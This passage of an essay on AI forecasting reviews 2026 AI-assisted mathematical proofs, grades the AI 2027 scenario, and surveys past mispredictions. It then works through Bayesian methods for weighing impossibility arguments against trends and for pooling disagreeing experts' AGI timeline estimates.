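OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, on 8 September 2026. The researchers had expected this to take almost 30 years, but it took 21 months. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work,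 which OpenAI denies having seen.

More results followed by the end of November:

- The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is another Millennium problem. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude on 20 November. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).
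- Alpöge and Buckmaster proved, with heavy use of AI, that infinite speeds can arise in the Navier–Stokes equations even without an outside force. Terence Tao describes the result in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026).
- OpenAI's AI proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross et al., November 2026). This is half of a Millennium problem, and the other half was still open.

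According to Todd, AI had also solved hundreds of other long-standing problems by October. People played a large part in some of this work. Alpöge, for instance, guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude pulled ahead near the end.

Few people predicted this. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040 at 30% or less, while another quarter put it at 81% or more. Todd gave it a 7% chance by December 2027, having expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

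The researchers also misjudged the order in which abilities would arrive. Their 2054 date for a Millennium problem was later than the 2047 date for HLMI in the previous survey, so they seem to have thought such a proof was beyond ordinary human-level work. AI has now produced the proof while still failing at much ordinary work, including all of the Epoch AI tasks that Hong tested in November. The early proof is a strong reason to doubt forecasts that placed advanced mathematics among the last abilities AI would gain before AGI. It is a weaker reason to expect every other ability to arrive 28 years early, especially since computers can check proofs far more easily than most office work.

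### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) unusually gave a detailed scenario with numbers that others could check. In it, AI takes over all coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. The group later explained that when they published the scenario in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

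In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with actual events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated the pace of progress on each measure as a percentage of the pace in the scenario, and put the overall pace at about 65%.

The results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025, while companies in the scenario did so in June. Time horizons grew at 104% of the predicted pace when measured against the path the group's model implied, but at only 66% when measured against a graph the group had published by mistake.

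The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. The 65% estimate gives equal weight to broad categories of prediction. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the individual predictions instead, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, though they considered this method a worse guide.

They raised their estimate to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. We can convert these figures into dates by dividing the time between the scenario's publication and its events by the pace. The start of 2027 was 21 months after publication and the end was 33 months after. At 65% of the predicted pace, these become 32 and 51 months, so the events of 2027 would run from about December 2027 to July 2029. At 80%, they would run from about June 2027 to September 2028.

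In February, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI's speedup of AI research was behind the scenario's schedule. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, they estimated that it was five months ahead. This speedup matters more than the other measures because the rest of the scenario depends on it, but it is also one of the hardest to measure.

The forecasters graded their own scenario and had to decide how to treat unclear cases. But they published their individual grades, and some of the most important comparisons use public figures. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. Critics who dismissed the scenario as hype were wrong about its first year and a half, though its most dramatic predictions are for 2027.

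### Missed dates since the 1950s

Early AI researchers made much worse forecasts in the other direction. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes many of them. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 39 years later, in 1997. In 1965, Simon wrote that machines would be able "within twenty years" to do "any work a man can do", and six decades later they still cannot. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, but he had written in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of AI "within a generation".

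In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec expected exponential growth in computing power to produce computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. According to the Archive, he was right about computing power, but computers had not gained those abilities by then. Forecasters who extend today's trend in compute could likewise predict computing power correctly and still misjudge when humanlike abilities will arrive.

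Some later predictions failed partly because a job involves more than one skill. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss, since the number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That growth shows Hinton's advice was bad, but it could have happened even if AI read scans better than radiologists did by 2021, because demand for scans can grow and radiologists also consult with other doctors and carry out procedures.

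In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, hoped that his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence at 16. By 2020, the project's driverless taxis served only parts of Phoenix, Arizona. They have since spread to several other cities, but teenagers still learn to drive. The cars could already drive themselves in good conditions, but the project still had to handle rare situations and expand to new places. An AI that can do most of an office job may face similar delays.

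More recently, several company leaders have made predictions that did not come true on time. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, which the Ledger also counts as a miss. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September 2026, a year after that deadline, Claude was writing over 90% of the code at Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). This fits Todd's description of leaders as right about the direction but too early, at least for their own companies.

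Amodei's and Altman's forecasts for AGI are still unresolved. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei as expecting AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Altman has said AGI will probably arrive before Donald Trump's presidency ends in January 2029.

### Dreyfus on chess, and Minsky and Papert on perceptrons

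Critics of AI also have a reputation for making famous errors. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in a 1965 report for RAND that no chess program could yet play even amateur chess. Two years later, a program written at MIT beat him. AI researchers enjoyed the result, but Dreyfus replied that his report had described only the programs of the time.

Dreyfus's broader argument did suggest a limit on how well programs could play chess. Dreyfus thought that strong players see at once which part of the board matters and then calculate only a few lines of play, rather than working through thousands of possible moves. On this view, a program without this ability would have to examine too many positions to play at the highest level. Deep Blue played at that level by examining up to 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus may well have been right about how people play chess, but this did not prove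 that a machine had to play the same way.

In 1969, Minsky and Seymour Papert published mathematical proofs about perceptrons, an early type of neural network. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and answers 1 if the total is greater than some threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and must answer 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights v and w and the threshold t. The perceptron then has to satisfy four conditions:

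- When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the answer must be 0, so t is at least 0.
- When only the first input is 1, the answer must be 1, so v > t.
- When only the second input is 1, the answer must be 1, so w > t.
- When both inputs are 1, the answer must be 0, so v + w is at most t.

The middle two conditions give v + w > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so v + w > t, which contradicts the last condition. No choice of weights works, so training can't find one. Minsky and Papert proved more general results of this kind for larger perceptrons.

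A network with one more layer does not have this limitation. One unit can detect whether at least one input is 1, another can detect whether both are, and a third can output 1 if only the first is active. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers made networks more powerful, but doubted that anyone would find a good way to train them. They described this as an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and called for research to confirm or reject it. The book's theorems about perceptrons still hold, but many readers came away believing that it had also proved neural networks to be a dead end. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers, and developers still use it to train language models.

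### Does short-range accuracy carry over to AGI dates?

The available evidence gives little reason to adopt the AGI dates of the people who best predicted last year's benchmark scores. Epoch AI found that respondents to the AI Digest survey who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

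Two people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what those scores mean for AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who at the time expected it to take decades. Much of their disagreement was over whether high scores mean AGI is close, so a year of accurate score forecasts would not settle it.

In the 2022 tournament, too, participants' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. The catastrophe questions concerned risk rather than AGI dates, but they were similar long-range judgments. A single person's record can also be mixed. *2025 in AI predictions* credits Marcus with correctly predicting that no AI system would complete more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of 2025, but he was wrong about Schmidt's forecast.

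The recent forecasting errors should still change some people's minds. People who expected AGI late because they thought AI would struggle with research mathematics for decades no longer have that reason. The errors are much weaker evidence against expecting AGI late because models handle long, messy jobs poorly, though rising scores on paid freelance projects count against that view as well. Forecasters have also overestimated some trends. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that an online forecasting community had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute and in the number of research papers.

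Lists of famous errors are an even poorer guide because of how people compile them. The Archive accepts only predictions that have failed or are still open, so a forecaster who was right nine times out of ten would appear there only for the one error. People also remember bold claims by famous people more easily than cautious ones. For example, hardly anyone quotes the 67 computer scientists whom the British researcher Donald Michie polled in 1972, two years after the *Life* article, most of whom thought human-level AI was at least 50 years away.

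Such lists are also more likely to catch predictions that were too early than predictions that were too late. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and marks the prediction false. OpenAI solved one about eight months after that deadline, with a different kind of system. The median researcher's date, 2054, was 28 years too late, but someone who checks predictions only after their deadlines pass would not notice the error until then.

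Questions that ask when something will happen can create the opposite bias. The tournament's question about an Olympiad gold medal could be settled by 2025 only because AI won one so early. If AI had still been far from a gold medal, the question would have stayed open, and forecasters who expected one too soon might not have been scored in the first round. Questions with a fixed date avoid both problems, because everyone is scored on the same day whatever happens. The tournament's next group of fixed-date questions will be settled in 2030, including the one on whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists.

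## How to weigh an impossibility argument against a trend

A forecaster can use both a proof that AGI is impossible and a graph on which AI's abilities double every few months, because either might be wrong.

The method comes from research on catastrophes. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) ask what to believe after reading a report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is flawed. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the report calls the disaster impossible, its figure is zero, so doubt about the argument can only raise the estimate.

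### Allowing for a flawed argument

Let S mean that an impossibility argument is sound and applies to the machines companies are building. A forecast for AGI by the end of 2036, say, then has two parts:

P(AGI) = P(S) × P(AGI | S) + P(not S) × P(AGI | not S).

The vertical bar means "given that". If the argument rules out AGI altogether, P(AGI | S) is zero. Suppose a forecaster sets the argument aside, looks at the trends, and gives AGI a 60% chance by 2036.

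| Credence in the argument | Calculation | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 × 60% | 57% |
| 50% | 0.50 × 60% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.10 × 60% | 6% |

Someone who finds the argument convincing still cannot put the chance at zero. To put it below 1%, they would have to be more than 98% sure the argument is correct.

An argument against language models alone leaves other methods open, so P(AGI | S) might be 20% rather than zero. A 50% credence in S would then give a 40% chance of AGI. The 60% for P(AGI | not S) must not already be reduced to allow for the chance that S is true. The LEAP experts' overall 40% chance by 2050, for example, already allows for the possibility that AGI does not come this century, so multiplying it by P(not S) would probably count some of the same doubt twice.

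Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation to judge whether it is sound. The physicist Lord Kelvin used the Earth's loss of heat to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody then knew that radioactive decay produces heat. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

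The weakest part of an impossibility argument about AI is often its mathematical model. Suppose someone is 95% sure of the Ingenia theorem's unproved assumption, 99% sure of its proof, and 20% sure that its mathematical problem represents the task engineers face. Multiplying these gives a 19% credence in the argument, which leads to a forecast of about 49%. If a computer checked every step of the proof, the credence would still be 19%.

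Several arguments together deserve more credence than one. If three independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 27% (1 − 0.9³). But if all three depend on the same doubtful premise, they will tend to fail together, and that chance could be little more than 10%.

### What new abilities do to the argument

Progress in AI can change P(S). Suppose a certain ability had only a 5% chance of appearing by now if the argument is sound, and a 60% chance if it is not. Then the ability appears. By Bayes' rule,

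P(S | ability) = (P(S) × 5%) / (P(S) × 5% + P(not S) × 60%).

A 50% credence in the argument falls to about 8%, and the forecast for 2036 rises from 30% to 55%. A 90% credence falls to 43%, and the forecast rises from 6% to 34%. In both cases the odds that the argument is right fall by a factor of twelve, because the success was twelve times as likely if the argument is wrong as if it is right.

If the ability had not appeared, the odds that the argument is right would have risen about 2.4-fold (95% / 40%), so roughly three independent failures offset one success. A fair tally needs both, but companies announce their successes more readily than their failures. Several successes may also share a cause. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 came from similar models within a few months, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated successes.

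The percentages are judgments, and people can easily adjust them after the fact. Defenders of an argument should therefore name the abilities it makes unlikely before anyone knows the results. Landgrebe and Smith did this in 2019 when they said machines would not master open-ended dialogue.

The calculation leaves a credence unchanged if the argument implies nothing about present systems. If the ability was 60% likely whether or not the argument is sound, a credence of 50% stays at 50%. Lucas and Penrose's argument, for example, implies nothing about whether a machine can produce ordinary mathematical proofs. Landgrebe and Smith's argument now comes close to implying nothing about present systems. They accept that language models are computable partial models of a complex system, and cite mostly correct syntax as an example of what such models can capture. They deny only that anyone can model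 the whole of human cognition, so even many partial successes barely test their claim.

If no AI success could weaken an impossibility argument, no AI failure can support it either, so its defenders cannot cite a chatbot's blunders as evidence. Nor can an employer use it to predict which jobs machines will be unable to do next year. Its credibility has to come entirely from premises that nobody has proved, which is a reason for caution.

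Defenders sometimes move from a bold version of an argument to a cautious one after an AI system shows a surprising ability. Suppose someone had assigned a probability of 40% to the bold version, 10% to the cautious version, and 50% to the view that both are wrong. The ability had a 5% chance of appearing if the bold version was true, and a 60% chance under either of the other two views. After it appears, the bold version has a probability of about 5%, the cautious version 16%, and the view that both are wrong 79%. The cautious version gains only about 6 of the 35 percentage points that the bold version loses, and the rest go to the view that both are wrong.

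### Questions to ask of an impossibility argument

A proof sets a limit on a precisely defined task, which may differ from the task named in the paper's title. For example, Van Rooij and her co-authors treat the Ingenia theorem as a lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI. Guerzhoy replies that an idealized task gives a lower bound only if it is no harder than the real one. Their idealized task is easier than the real one in some ways, but it also requires the engineer's method to cope with patterns that may never occur in human behaviour.

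A useful test of an impossibility argument is whether the same reasoning would rule out something machines already do. Guerzhoy's ImageNet example applies this test, and a reader can follow it without finding the faulty step in the proof. Defenders can narrow the argument to exclude photographs, but they then have to say what human behaviour has that photographs lack, and show that this makes human behaviour harder to learn.

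Brcic and Yampolskiy sort impossibility results into five kinds, according to whether they come from limits on deduction, limits on induction, loss of information, conflicting goals or a shortage of computing resources. Many real limits on AI also apply to people. For example, nobody has shown that a person can solve the halting problem in every case. A limit that people share cannot rule out AGI, which only has to match people, though it may still matter for superintelligence.

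The last thing to look for is an unproved assumption. Brcic and Yampolskiy's table of results records whether each one has a proof, and some of the proofs hold only under conditions such as perfect information and infinite speed. The table doesn't include a result that machines cannot match human intelligence, though Brcic and Yampolskiy assume from the start that intelligent behaviour is computable. An unproved assumption can still deserve high credence, but wide acceptance is no reason to put P(S) near 100%, because complexity theorists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for years before AI refuted it in October 2026.

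### Questions to ask of a trend

A trend is also an argument, with a premise that the future will continue the past, and it needs equally close questioning.

- What drives it? If forecasters know the cause, they can ask when it will run out. For training compute, the main cause is rising budgets, which have a limit. A curve that nobody can explain may bend without warning, in either direction.
- Does it measure the target? Landgrebe and Smith cite findings that language models, when they act as judges, favour longer answers and are swayed by citations and formatting, whether or not the answer is correct. Rising scores from such a judge may partly reflect style. People's reports about themselves can mislead as well. In a 2025 METR trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Some forecasts of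 an intelligence explosion rely on similar reports from AI companies' staff.
- How long has it held, compared with how far the forecast extends it? Since GPT-4, time horizons at 50% success have gone from about four minutes to a working week, which is roughly nine doublings. Six more would be a moderate extension. The faster growth rate, however, dates only from 2024.
- What would break it? A forecaster who cannot name any result that would count against the trend has the same problem as the defender of an untestable impossibility argument.

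Sarma and colleagues suggest that testing models from training runs costing $10 billion or more could settle whether scaling is enough. The tests would measure how well these models handle unfamiliar problems, questions of cause and effect, and long tasks with many steps. If performance on such tasks stayed brittle despite much more compute, the case for a missing ingredient would be stronger. Further rises in benchmark scores would not settle the question, because both sides expect them.

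They also describe a strong form of that case, in which present systems can neither reach AGI nor invent the method that would. This matters because many short timelines assume that AI systems doing research will find whatever is missing. If an AI system improved how models learn, that would be much stronger evidence against the strong form than another high exam score.

Sarma and colleagues name two results that should make people with long timelines reconsider: AI that completes weeks-long software projects by itself, and AI systems that substantially automate more than half of AI research. Anthropic estimated Claude's share at 26% in August 2026.

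### What remains if neither is trusted

Someone might distrust both the proofs and the graphs, and know only that people have tried to build AGI for a long time without success. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially considers every value of that chance from 0 to 100% equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success in the next trial is

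1 / (n + 2).

AI research is usually dated to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so about 70 years have passed without AGI. The chance of AGI next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. The chance that the next ten years all pass without AGI is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 71/81. That leaves a 10/81 chance, or about 12%, of AGI within ten years.

The rule can give absurd answers to people who know more than it assumes. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that it gives a ten-year-old child an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old man an 81/82 chance. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) observes that the rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of achieving AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and an estimate that starts far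 too high will still be too high after decades of failure.

Davidson's solution is to choose a more sensible chance for the first year. He looks at how often comparable efforts succeeded, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and settles on 1 in 300, with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the first-year chance is 1/M, the chance of success in the next k years after n failures becomes

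k / (M + n + k − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where M is 2. If M is 300, the chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026 is 10/379, or 2.6%. Across Davidson's range for M, the chance runs from 0.9% to 5.6%.

A calendar year may not be the right unit, though. Davidson also tries counting each 1% increase in researchers' total effort, or in the compute used to train the largest AI system, as a trial. If training compute grows fivefold in a year, that year contains about 160 compute trials. In 2021 his central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% with calendar years, 8% with research effort and 15% with compute. He combined them, gave an initial weight of 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built, and arrived at 8%. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

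That initial weight on "never" has very different effects in the two methods. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a version of Laplace's rule that allows for the possibility that a pattern has no exceptions. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) shows that if this possibility gets half the initial weight, the chance of an exception in the next trial, after n trials without one, is 1/(n + 2)². For AGI next year this is 1 in 5,184, and for the next ten years it is about 0.2%. These estimates are so low because Laplace's rule starts by treating early success as very likely, which makes 70 years of failure strong evidence for "never". If the first-year chance was 1 in 300, failure for 70 years was 81% likely even if AGI is possible. Giving "never" half the initial weight then lowers the ten-year estimate only from 2.6% to 1.2%. The long wait for AGI is therefore weak evidence that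 it is impossible, unless one thinks it should have been easy.

Davidson deliberately leaves out evidence about how close AI is to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. If you accept the measurements made since then, the omission probably now makes those figures too low.

These estimates are still useful as a fallback in case a trend breaks. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that present trends will continue and that they measure what matters, an 80% chance of AGI by 2036 if so, and Laplace's 12% if not. The total is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 12%, or about 60%, the figure used in the examples above. With Davidson's 2.6% as the fallback, it would be 57%. The choice of fallback matters more the less a forecaster trusts the trend.

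### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose one expert puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 5% and another at 65%. The ordinary average is 35%. Another way to combine the forecasts is to take the geometric mean of their odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, and a 65% chance is odds of 13 to 7. Multiplying 1/19 by 13/7 and taking the square root gives about 0.31, which converts back to a chance of about 24%.

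Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that the right way to combine experts' estimates depends on how the experts reached them. The ordinary average is correct if one expert has the right model and nobody knows which one. The formula for impossibility arguments is such an average, with P(S) as the weight on the argument. The geometric method suits experts who report the same evidence.

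A third method, multiplying the experts' odds, suits experts with independent evidence. It also requires knowing what probability each expert started from. If both started at 50%, the combined estimate is 9%. If both started at Laplace's 12%, it is 42%, because one expert then found strong evidence for AGI and the other only modest evidence against it. Experts on AI mostly study the same graphs, so multiplying their odds would usually count the same evidence twice.

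*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that the geometric method typically beats the ordinary average on real-world data, perhaps because it gives more weight to very low probabilities.

As with the AI Impacts survey, though, a single answer of zero would make the combined estimate zero. Adamczewski tried replacing extreme answers with milder ones, but the result then depends largely on the replacement value chosen. Replacing zero with 1% and combining it with 65% gives 12%, while replacing it with 0.1% gives 4%.

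The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* raises another objection, which also applies to AGI. Suppose the possibilities are that AGI arrives by 2036, later, or never. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different possibility and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric method gives every possibility about 32.5%, for a total of only 97%, although one of them must be true. Scaling the figures up to 100% fixes the total, but then the chance of AGI by 2036 depends on whether the experts were asked about "later" and "never" separately.

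When an impossibility argument conflicts with a trend, it is better to combine the two sides' forecasts with an ordinary average, weighting each side by how likely its reasoning is to be right. The two sides disagree about which account of AI is correct, and a compromise between the accounts might not describe anything real. The geometric method makes more sense for forecasters who share an approach but differ over details, such as two people who extend the same trend at different rates.

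### Weighting experts by their record

Equal weights seem unfair if one expert has been right much more often. A common remedy, which the economists John Bates and Clive Granger proposed in 1969, is to weight forecasters in inverse proportion to their average squared error. If one expert's average squared error is half the other's, the more accurate expert gets two-thirds of the weight. The combined chance in the example becomes 45% if the more accurate expert said 65%, and 25% if that expert said 5%.

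In practice the gain is often disappointing. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, describes the long-standing puzzle that simple equal weights often do better than sophisticated ones. Estimated weights contain errors, which can reduce accuracy by more than the weighting improves it. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) likewise warns that weights can be unstable when there is little data, and that experts' past forecasts are hard to collect.

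AGI is a particularly bad case. Sarma and colleagues find that the field has too few settled forecasts to check anyone's calibration, and a single surprise can dominate those few. For example, weighting the two groups in the 2022 tournament by the probability each gave to an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad would give the experts 79% of the weight and the superforecasters 21%, though both groups thought it very unlikely. Accuracy about next year's benchmark scores has so far been little help in judging who is right on AGI.

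It is sensible to move only part of the way from equal weights to the weights the record suggests. In the example, moving halfway gives the more accurate expert 58% of the weight. If that expert said 65%, the combined chance is 40%. The record should count for more if the past questions resemble the present one. For example, forecasts of how much paid work AI could do unaided are more relevant to the LEAP test than forecasts of exam scores.

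A failed prediction should also count only once. If someone has already lowered P(S) because machines did what the argument's defenders thought unlikely, giving those defenders less weight for the same mistake would penalize the argument twice.
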